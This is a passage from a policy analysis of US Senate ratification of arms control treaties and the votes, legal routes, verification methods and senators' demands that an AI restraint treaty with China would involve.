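Four treaties are still a small sample, and the pairs do not match closely. SALT II covered more than SALT I, and New START had a new inspection system for senators to examine. The study also uses left-right voting scores to measure how hawkish senators were, and by that measure Nunn was slightly more dovish than the senator whose vote Carter needed. Partisanship is another problem, because in the model a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves the same as a more hawkish one.

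The model also assumes that the president delivers side-payments only if the treaty passes, but Carter's defense increase went ahead without a vote on the treaty. It treats the rival's concession as fixed, too, although a rival might demand better terms after seeing the side-payments. Kreps and colleagues note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending Carter and Obama offered.

The theory is also hard to refute, because a Democrat's treaty that passes can be explained by the president having met the premium, and one that fails by the premium having been too high. The 1999 test ban vote would have been a useful case to add, since Clinton offered six safeguards and still could not win over a prominent hawk.

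Survey experiments give more direct evidence about voters. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) used a series of them and found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation with an enemy. But experiments on the public do not show how senators would vote, and in a December 2010 poll cited by Kreps and colleagues, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START. *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks 2022) argues that hawks may also have a disadvantage abroad, which could offset their advantage at home.

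### Polarization and the decline of the treaty

Studies of larger samples include many treaties unrelated to weapons. Kelley and Pevehouse's *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* covers 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that came under the Senate process after 1967. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, and the United States eventually ratified about three-quarters of the 352. Treaties took an average of 1.8 years to reach the Senate and another two years to get consent.

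Conservative senators slow treaties down. Kelley and Pevehouse found that the Senate took nearly 40 percent longer when the Foreign Relations chair was one standard deviation more conservative than average. In earlier work they cite, David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman found in 2003 that conservatives were more likely to add reservations, and Krutz and Peake, in *Treaty Politics and the Rise of Executive Agreements*, found that whether a third of the senators, or the committee chair, could block a treaty depended on their ideology.

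Presidents with more allies in Congress took longer to send treaties to the Senate. Kelley and Pevehouse's model predicted a wait nearly three years longer when the president's party held 50 percent of the seats in Congress instead of 35 percent. They argue that a president with a friendly Congress would rather use the Senate's time to pass domestic laws. Treaties that also needed a new law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, took about 40 percent longer to win consent. But the sample excludes bilateral treaties, so it leaves out SALT, INF and START.

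*Dysfunctional Diplomacy* (Peake, 2022) examines 1,000 treaties and more than 3,000 executive agreements from 1949 to 2020. Its analysis indicates that polarization has made the Senate less likely to approve multilateral agreements and that presidents increasingly act on their own authority, according to a review by Pop-Lazić (2023), *Consequences of Party Polarisation in the US Congress on US Diplomacy*. However, the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) notes that many studies, but not all, find that polarization has spread to foreign policy.

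Senior Republicans' endorsements may also have lost some influence. In 1997 Bob Dole's support made it easier for Republicans to vote for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In December 2012 he came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to support a convention on the rights of disabled people, but the vote was 61 to 38, short of the required two-thirds, according to *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*. The two treaties are too different for a strict comparison.

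Presidents now make far fewer treaties. The Senate approved an average of just over 15 a year from 1930 to 1999, according to Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?*. There were 60 treaties in the 1997–98 Congress but only 3 in the 2021–22 Congress, according to slides published by the Mid-Coast Forum. Treaties made up 69 percent of the country's international agreements in its first fifty years and about 6 percent from 1939 to 1989, according to the same slides. Most of the shift to executive agreements therefore happened before the recent rise in polarization, though polarization may help explain the drop since 2008.

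Obama concluded 524 executive agreements in his first term, according to *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, but he used treaties much less than earlier presidents, even though his party controlled the Senate. *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* attributes his limited use of treaties partly to polarization and conservative opposition. Kelley and Pevehouse's theory would suggest that he had better uses for a friendly Senate's time. Both explanations could be true, since a treaty that conservatives intend to resist also takes more of that time.

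### One president can leave a treaty

Joining a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without asking for the Senate's approval. *The Asymmetrical Nature of the U.S. Treaty* examines this mismatch. The most important arms control example is the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 88 to 2. George W. Bush gave Russia the six months' notice the treaty required in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. Bush wanted to build missile defenses and did not claim that Russia had broken the treaty. Members of the House sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

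Russia responded to the withdrawal the next day by announcing that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The Senate had approved that treaty with 87 votes, but it had never taken effect.

The United States also left the INF Treaty, even though 93 senators had voted for it. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, but stayed in and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. Trump withdrew in August 2019. He had a better reason than Bush had in 2002, since NATO allies agreed that Russia was cheating, but he did not need the Senate's agreement to withdraw.

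In 2020 Trump also withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. Congress had tried to slow him down with a law requiring 120 days' warning before he gave formal notice. But he gave notice in May without waiting, and the withdrawal took effect in November.

Republican presidents both signed and ended all three of these treaties. A president's reputation as a hawk may help a treaty through the Senate, but it does not stop a later president from withdrawing.

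Treaties have still lasted longer than some of the alternatives. In 2022 Marco Rubio said non-treaty agreements "are very likely to vanish with the election of a new president", according to Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022). The nuclear deal with Iran, which Obama made without the Senate's consent, lasted less than three years before Trump left it. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years. Senate approval may be part of the reason, though presidents also tend to seek it for agreements that already have broad support.

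Easy withdrawal makes an American promise less valuable to the other government, which may have to destroy weapons or admit inspectors in return for it. The promise can also be weakened because Senate consent is hard to get. In theory, American negotiators can demand better terms by arguing that anything less would fail to win two-thirds of the Senate. Kelley and Pevehouse warn that other governments may instead conclude that the United States will never join, and stop making concessions.

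But easy withdrawal can also win votes in the Senate. In 1997 Clinton helped secure Trent Lott's vote by promising to be prepared to withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention if other countries abused it. A treaty that was harder to leave might be worth more to the other government but harder to get through the Senate.

### How much ten cases can prove

Ten cases are enough to disprove a simple rule, such as that a long delay is fatal, but too few to measure how much each cause contributed. Even the party pattern could be chance. Both failures were among the four Democratic treaties, which would happen about 13 percent of the time if the president's party made no difference. The result is similar for the 15 agreements that Kreps and colleagues tabulate. Democrats signed six, including both that failed, which chance would produce about 14 percent of the time. Kreps and colleagues conclude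 that the parties' success rates do not differ significantly, although Republican presidents usually win larger majorities.

The cases are also not fully independent. Many senators voted on several of the treaties, and Lott's experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 affected how he handled the test ban in 1999.

Selection is a more serious problem, because presidents choose which treaties the Senate sees. In March 2013, 28 Republican senators declared that they opposed the Arms Trade Treaty, a multilateral agreement on weapons exports. Obama signed it that September but did not send it to the Senate until December 2016, and the Senate never voted on it.

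Because the table leaves out treaties like this one, its eight approvals probably make the Senate look more willing to consent than it is. The side-payments may be unrepresentative too, because a president who expects to have to concede too much may never send the treaty to the Senate. The chiefs' perfect record of support may mean only that presidents drop or rewrite treaties the military opposes. Kelley and Pevehouse found no sign that presidents' choices about which signed treaties to submit had distorted their results on Senate delay. But their check could not include treaties that presidents never signed because they expected to lose.

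## The Senate votes an AI restraint treaty would need

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026 and discussed AI at the last two meetings. They have made some promises, but none needs a Senate vote. Neither government has announced talks on an AI restraint treaty. The Senate has never voted on one, so any estimate of such a treaty's chances is an inference from older treaties and senators' proposals on AI.

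### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the two commitments together as its seventh item. The White House announced them in nearly the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, but it called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers.

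Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

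Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, was more hopeful by November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that they both wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

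The Chinese account does not confirm this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for cooperation against AI safety risks and says AI must remain under human control, but the article does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

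These all appear to be political commitments. The Chinese list from September mentions no signed text on AI, although it says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. President Biden and Xi made a similar promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Either side can abandon such promises without giving notice. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

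### Three possible agreements and their legal routes

The least demanding agreement the talks could produce would turn the incident channel into a firm duty to notify. Each government would have to tell the other if, for example, an AI system escaped its developer's control or attacked foreign infrastructure by mistake. A president could agree to this through a political commitment or an executive agreement. The 1963 hotline with Moscow and a 1971 agreement to give notice of nuclear accidents both took effect without a Senate vote. A duty to notify would not limit weapons, so the 1961 law on arms limits would not apply.

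A second possibility is a set of shared testing standards. The governments would agree on which dangerous abilities to test for, and how, before a company releases a model. Officials can exchange methods without asking Congress, and Bessent expects them to do so. But the president would need a law to make American companies run the tests, and the administration prefers voluntary arrangements. When it issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A binding version could be a congressional-executive agreement, in which one bill would approve the standards and require companies to meet them.

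The most ambitious agreement would be a verified cap or pause on building more powerful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft in November 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Outside analysts estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about twenty times that many. Anyone with more than about two standard servers' worth of advanced chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities, and the agreement would also ban some AI research. The institute acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.

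A cap this strict would probably have to go to the Senate as a treaty, but it is unclear whether senators would treat a limit on commercial AI as arms control.

A president who wanted to avoid the two-thirds vote could cite the Interim Agreement of 1972, which Congress approved by joint resolution. That precedent would fit a pause of two or three years better than a permanent cap. But hardly anyone in Congress voted against the Interim Agreement, whereas senators who opposed an AI pause would probably argue that the president had chosen a joint resolution because a treaty lacked the votes.

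Even with a treaty, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law, because private companies own nearly all advanced AI in the United States and the government would need power to inspect their data centers and punish violations. The House would therefore have a say in any binding cap, whichever route the president chose.

### Counting to 67

Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). One report gives them 56 seats to 44 in the Senate that sits from January 2027. That count is unconfirmed, and each seat fewer would add one to the number of Republicans needed. If it is right, and if all 100 senators vote and every Democrat agrees, the requirements are as follows:

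| Agreement | Likely route | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Political commitment or executive agreement | None | None |
| Voluntary testing standards | Political commitment | None | None |
| Binding testing standards | Congressional-executive agreement | 60, to end a filibuster | 4 |
| Verified cap or pause | Joint resolution | 60, to end a filibuster | 4 |
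| Verified cap or pause | Treaty | 67 | 11 |

Eleven is a quarter of the 44 Republicans. Applying the Republican share from three earlier votes to the new Senate shows how much depends on which precedent an AI treaty would follow:

| Earlier vote | Republicans in favor | Same share of 44 | Total with 56 Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | 4 of 55 | About 3 | 59, so it fails |
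| New START, 2010 | 13 of 42 | About 14 | 70, so it passes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 29 of 55 | About 23 | 79, so it passes |

This illustration is not a forecast, because few of the Republicans who cast those votes are still in the Senate and an AI treaty would raise questions that none of the earlier treaties did.

The comparison also leaves out who is president. Democratic presidents signed the test ban and New START, but Trump will be president until January 2029, for as long as the Senate elected in 2026 sits. That Senate would probably consider an AI treaty only if Trump submitted one. Republicans have been much more willing to support treaties from presidents of their own party. If they backed a Trump treaty as strongly as they backed Reagan's INF Treaty, about 40 of the 44 would vote yes. A Democratic president elected in 2028 might want a treaty more, but would face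 a different Senate and Republicans with more reason to oppose it.

Democratic unity on an AI treaty is also an assumption. Democrats have voted almost unanimously for nuclear treaties since 1988, but those treaties did not restrict some of the country's most valuable companies, as an AI treaty would. If the same share of Republicans supported an AI treaty as supported New START, it could lose only three Democratic votes and still pass.

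The new Democratic majority will also choose the majority leader and the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, so no Republican could hold a treaty back from either post, as Jesse Helms did. If united, the majority could vote down conditions meant to kill a treaty, but it could not overcome opposition from more than a third of the senators voting.

### Trump's position

Trump has repeatedly rejected new limits on AI. At the September summit he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and described the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to Mills. The Straits Times reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also said he would not allow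 strong rules meant to suppress the technology.

His administration treats America's lead in AI as a defense. Bessent said in November that American labs had to stay ahead to protect the country against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers.

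Whether a cap would protect the American lead depends on its terms. A cap that froze both countries at their current levels would keep the United States ahead, but China might refuse to sign. If the cap let both build up to the same ceiling, China could catch up, and the administration would have to abandon its main argument. Henry Jackson's demand for equal numbers in 1972 suited a country that feared falling behind, but senators who believe the United States is ahead may not want equal limits.

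Trump has so far shown no interest in asking the Senate to approve a treaty, but he could still change his mind. He has said he wants some guardrails, and he accepted the incident channel despite his dislike of regulation. If he did propose a treaty, his record of opposing limits would make it more convincing to doubtful Republicans, as the theory of the hawk's advantage predicts. He therefore has the best chance of any president of getting 67 votes.

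### Where senators stand

Several Democrats already want an agreement. On September 23, seventeen senators, about a quarter of the votes a treaty needs, wrote to Trump about his coming talks with Xi. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes their letter as a request for a formal agreement on developing, testing and using the most advanced models. The senators wanted human control over autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". Their request sounds most like binding testing standards, though the demand for verification could also support a cap.

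Maria Cantwell, who signed the letter, is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and represents Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon are based. Her signature suggests that a senator from a technology state would not necessarily oppose an agreement. But the letter asked for talks, and it would be harder for her to vote for a treaty that stopped those companies from training new models.

Other senators want stricter domestic limits. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, *Reason* reported in November. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, called in December for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centers, according to *Senator Elissa Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development* (Popli, 2026).

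Slotkin also wants to stop selling advanced chips to China, so she and other supporters of a pause might reject a treaty that rewarded China with better access to chips. Her remark that "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing" may appeal to Democrats but will not help win over eleven Republicans.

Josh Hawley of Missouri is a more natural partner for treaty supporters than most Republican senators. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. Hawley's sponsorship shows that a conservative can support compulsory testing, including tests for whether people might lose control of a system. If enacted, the bill would also give the United States something to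 offer in talks on shared standards.

But Hawley is deeply suspicious of China. Eight months earlier he had introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and forbid American companies from doing AI research there. He might accept strict rules for American companies and still reject an agreement that relied on Chinese promises. He is therefore more likely to support a testing law than a treaty, but his support for a treaty would reassure other Republicans because he is hard to convince.

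The China hawks include members of both parties. In 2025 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored a proposal to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. Bipartisan distrust of China could make an AI treaty harder for Trump to get through the Senate than SALT I was for Nixon, because Republicans who thought Trump had been too generous to China could find more Democratic allies than Republican critics of an arms deal had in 1972.

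Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has been the AI industry's most prominent ally. As chairman of the Commerce Committee, he promoted a plan in 2025 to keep states from regulating AI for ten years. Cantwell led the opposition, and the Senate removed the plan from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz in the end voting to remove it. The vote shows that the companies do not always win, but it is weak evidence of how senators would vote on a treaty, because many Republicans were defending their states' powers.

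If these positions hold, the eleven Republicans would have to include some who worry about AI itself, as Hawley does, and others who would follow Trump. Few Republicans have publicly favored an agreement with China to limit AI development, but senators seldom take positions on a treaty before a president proposes one. Many were still undecided on SALT II in the spring of 1979, after years of negotiation.

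### Company money and public opinion

Parts of the AI industry are prepared to spend heavily against regulation. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light rules. But in February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

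Neither donation was about a treaty, and companies might judge a treaty differently from a domestic law. One of the industry's main arguments against regulation is that an American law restrains American companies while their Chinese rivals carry on. In principle, a verified treaty would restrain both. But it would also put inspectors inside data centers that hold some of the world's most valuable trade secrets. The chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out, and AI companies would need a comparable commercial reason to want a treaty.

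An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But neither question was about a treaty with China, and people who want slower progress at home may not trust China to slow down too.

The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 despite strong public support, so polls showing support for an AI treaty are not a reliable guide to how senators would vote. AI may be different if voters come to care about it more than they did about nuclear tests, since it affects their jobs, electricity bills and children. Polls on whether people would change their vote over AI would predict the Senate's behavior better than polls on whether they worry about it.

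### Whether China could cheat

Opponents of a treaty would probably argue that American companies would obey it while China trained models in secret. This concern would have some basis, because cheating would be hard to detect. Governments can count missile silos from space, but a satellite photograph of a data center does not show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A finished model is a computer file that someone can copy in minutes. Cheating might also matter sooner than it would with nuclear weapons. A few hidden warheads would hardly alter the balance between two large arsenals, but one secret model might be far ahead of anything the treaty allowed.

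Supporters reply that inspectors should monitor the chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make and which use enormous amounts of electricity. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit 2023) described how inspections could work. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that snapshots from a sample of chips matched them. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could gather a large hidden supply.

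*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several of these at once. But some of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. The Senate would be voting partly on an unfinished system, as it was in 1999, when stockpile stewardship and the test ban's monitoring network were still incomplete.

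China's own chip industry is a harder problem. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips the United States would let them buy because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. While China remains behind, records from American and allied suppliers would cover much of its computing power. Inspectors would depend more on access to Chinese factories as those factories improve. American export controls may speed up that change, and many of the senators who most want reliable verification support them.

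More efficient training methods could also weaken a treaty. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a hidden cluster too small to matter this year might matter in three years. Supporters could answer, as they did on the test ban, that monitors only have to catch cheating that matters. For AI, that would be true only if the treaty's limits tightened as training became more efficient.

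For now, supporters probably have the better case on very large training projects, and opponents on small ones. That would favor a short-term treaty with a high ceiling over a permanent ban on anything above a low threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would answer that a high ceiling would allow the systems it fears. Some senators would then have to choose between a treaty they thought too weak to be useful and one they thought impossible to verify.

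### Who would vouch for an AI treaty

In the nuclear debates, hesitant senators could cite the Joint Chiefs and the directors of the weapons laboratories, who knew the classified facts and did not want the United States disarmed. Senators have no comparable institution to cite on AI.

The Joint Chiefs could testify on military uses, such as whether a rule requiring human involvement would put American forces at a disadvantage. They would have less authority on whether a commercial model might escape human control. The intelligence agencies would judge whether they could detect a secret Chinese project, as they once judged whether they could monitor Soviet missiles. A negative judgment could defeat the treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 despite the agencies' low confidence that they could monitor it, but chemical weapons had little military value to the United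 States.

The heads of the AI companies are the closest equivalent to the laboratory directors, because they know the most about what the newest systems can do. But the weapons laboratories worked for the government, which could promise them money and secure work under a treaty. AI companies have shareholders and customers, and a pause would hurt their business. If they opposed a treaty, senators could suspect them of protecting profits. Senators would also have reason to doubt their support if the treaty protected established companies from new competitors.

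The companies also disagree with each other, as their political donations show. Senators considering an AI treaty would hear executives openly contradict each other and scientists disagree about whether the danger is real, so every senator could find a respectable expert to support either vote.

Government testers might eventually fill the gap. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates advanced models, and it could tell the Senate which abilities are dangerous and whether tests can find them. But the center was founded only in 2023, under another name, and has far less standing than the Joint Chiefs had in 1963. The Energy Department's laboratories already have that standing, which may be one reason to favor Hawley and Blumenthal's plan to have the department run the tests.

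The nuclear comparison is also limited because Washington and Moscow were bargaining over weapons they owned. An AI treaty would restrict a civilian technology that hospitals, banks and schools use, so opponents could describe it as a tax on the whole economy. The Chemical Weapons Convention also reached into private industry, but it let companies keep making almost everything they already sold, while a cap on AI would stop AI developers from making their next product.

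### Whether the Senate could keep pace

The senators who wrote to Trump in September warned that "we cannot delay" because AI is developing so quickly. But the treaty process can be slow. Four of the eight Senate-approved arms control agreements compared earlier waited more than eight months between signature and vote, in addition to the time spent negotiating them.

An AI model can go from the best in the world to outdated while a treaty awaits a Senate vote. If negotiators based a limit on the most capable system of the day, many developers might be able to match that system by the time the Senate voted. New training methods might also have made the number of calculations used in training a poor measure of what a model can do.

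A treaty could avoid some further Senate votes by leaving technical details to a body that can revise them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, and in 2019 its members added the Novichok nerve agents to the strictest list without a new Senate vote. But no American company sells Novichok agents, so adding them was much less controversial than lowering a limit on computing power would be. Senators might refuse to let an international body make changes that could close a data center.

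The two governments could also start observing a limit while the Senate considered it, as Nixon's lawyers said he could do with SALT I. Trump could promise this for government AI projects, but he would probably need either new legislation or the companies' cooperation to stop private training. Jon Kyl objected to postponing the test ban vote because he said the treaty was restraining the country without the Senate's consent, and an early start could draw the same objection.

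Speed is therefore a good reason to begin with notification and testing, which the president could agree to in weeks, but a weaker reason never to seek a treaty. The 1963 test ban moved quickly, partly because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened people the year before. A serious AI accident might create similar urgency, though it could also lead senators to blame China and refuse any agreement.

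## What senators might demand in return for an AI treaty

No senator has said what they would want in return for supporting an AI restraint treaty, because no president has proposed one. Bills, letters and votes from 2025 and 2026 show what senators and interest groups want from AI policy. We can only infer from the nuclear debates whether senators would trade treaty votes for any of it, and how a particular demand would affect the treaty.

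Some senators might ask for little. The seventeen Democrats who wrote to Trump in September also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). But Democrats as a whole may ask for more from Trump than they did from Reagan, who won nearly all their votes for the INF Treaty without giving them anything notable in return. An AI treaty would affect American jobs and state laws, and Trump would need the votes of almost every Democrat or a great many Republicans.

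Congress could grant many of the concessions senators demand through the annual defense authorization act, which Jon Kyl used in 2009 to demand a nuclear modernization plan. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything in this year's bill because he wants more defense spending and money for the war with Iran. The House version authorizes about $1.15 trillion and includes an unrelated voting bill, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

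### Military and cyber programs outside the limits

Senators would almost certainly want the armed forces to keep their AI programs. Kennedy's 1963 test ban allowed underground tests, and Nixon's agreements did not restrict the Trident submarine or the B-1 bomber. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, the first year it gave them their own budget line, so exempting military AI would protect spending that Congress already supports.

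A treaty probably could not cover all military AI. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a total ban is unworkable because AI is a general-purpose technology that comes mostly from civilian engineers. They think governments could still ban particular uses if the rules were clear and each side could check the other's compliance. They also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, which is a bad sign for limits on AI that generals consider decisive.

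The harm from a military exemption would depend on its wording. If the treaty capped the size of training runs, the military could use smaller models in drones or logistics without weakening the cap. But an exemption for training larger models on military computers would defeat the treaty, because each government could use classified data centers to train the models it had forbidden its companies to train. Negotiators could exempt military uses and still apply the cap to every training run. Inspectors would then need a way to count the chips in a secret facility without learning what the military did with them.

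Cyber programs would be harder to exempt safely. In September the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the House, asked Trump to seek clear consequences for AI-enabled cyber activity against American infrastructure. Senators with the same worry would want the best available models to defend that infrastructure. They would have a serious case for exempting cyber defense from the cap, since larger models tend to be better at finding software flaws. But a model that finds flaws in American software can also find them in Chinese software, so the exemption would be easy to abuse.

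### Computers and staff to restart development

If China cheated, the United States would want to resume training quickly. The precedent is Kennedy's promise to maintain the nuclear weapons laboratories and the ability to resume atmospheric tests. No senator appears to have proposed a similar commitment for AI.

The closest existing idea is the National AI Research Resource, which would give scientists outside the big companies access to powerful computers. In 2023 a federal task force put its cost at $2.6 billion over six years, and senators of both parties introduced a bill to establish it. The senators wanted it for research, but a president could present a larger version as insurance against Chinese cheating.

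Insurance of that kind could be expensive. In 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said one of its Blackwell AI chips would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, not counting buildings and power, and would be out of date within a few years.

A cheaper method would be to rely on commercial data centers. Under a cap on training, companies would still use their chips to answer customers' questions, and those chips could train a larger model if the treaty collapsed. The government would need legal authority to take over the chips in an emergency and staff who knew how to use them. China could do the same. These preparations might deter both countries from cheating, but each might also mistake the other's for the start of a secret project.

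The research staff would be a problem for the treaty even if the computers were idle, because researchers keep their skills by doing research. If they spent the pause finding more efficient ways to train models, they would weaken the cap.

### Money for intelligence and verification

Hawks and supporters of restraint could both vote for better monitoring, which was one of the 1963 safeguards. The seventeen Democrats asked for technological verification, and Republicans who distrust China would probably want more intelligence on its data centers and chip factories.

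The money involved is small by Pentagon standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces chip export controls, received about $235 million for fiscal 2026. Doubling its budget would cost about 0.02 percent of the House defense bill. A full inspection system would cost more, but nobody has published a reliable estimate.

This spending would usually strengthen the treaty, though some American methods might alarm Beijing. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in one of its chips, citing calls in Washington for tracking features. Information that proves one side's compliance can also reveal its weaknesses to the other, a general problem that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified and Lamberth and Scharre describe. China would be much more likely to accept monitoring devices that its own engineers had helped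 design than ones that reported only to Washington.

### Tighter controls on chips for China

Senators' wishes are clearest on chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three export control bills to the defense bill. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, had been the last holdout, and *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported his change of position.

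| Bill | Lead senator | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Jim Banks, Indiana Republican | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese use of such chips in overseas data centers; give Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licenses |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton, Arkansas Republican | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
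| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Republican | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching controls |

The bills have support in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of Cotton's bill 42 to 0 in March, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, is a sponsor of Ricketts's bill. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported a December survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute in which 57 percent of Americans wanted strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent did not. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said there was up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

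The closest arms control precedent is the 1997 condition requiring Clinton to obtain assurances that the main exporters would keep their controls on chemicals. For AI, the direct cost would fall mainly on companies. Faisal reported that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter, and that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. Industry groups have lobbied hard against the bills, though Anthropic has not joined them. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got an earlier Banks proposal removed from the defense bill.

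Export controls would probably win hawks' votes, but they could drive China away from the treaty. Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China might object most to the MATCH Act, because its companies need foreign machines to make their own chips.

The controls would slow China's training for a while, but they could also speed up China's own chip industry, which would make inspections harder. If the treaty let both countries train up to the same ceiling, China could reasonably ask why it should accept inspections while the United States kept it from reaching that ceiling.

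If Congress passes the bills before a treaty exists, the president will not be able to offer them as a new concession, just as Clinton could not offer stewardship money as one in 1999. Hawks would probably demand instead that the president promise not to relax the controls. The chip ban's 18-month term might help negotiators, who could offer to let the ban lapse if China passed inspections. But many of the ban's sponsors would see that offer as a reason to oppose the treaty.

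### Preemption of state AI laws

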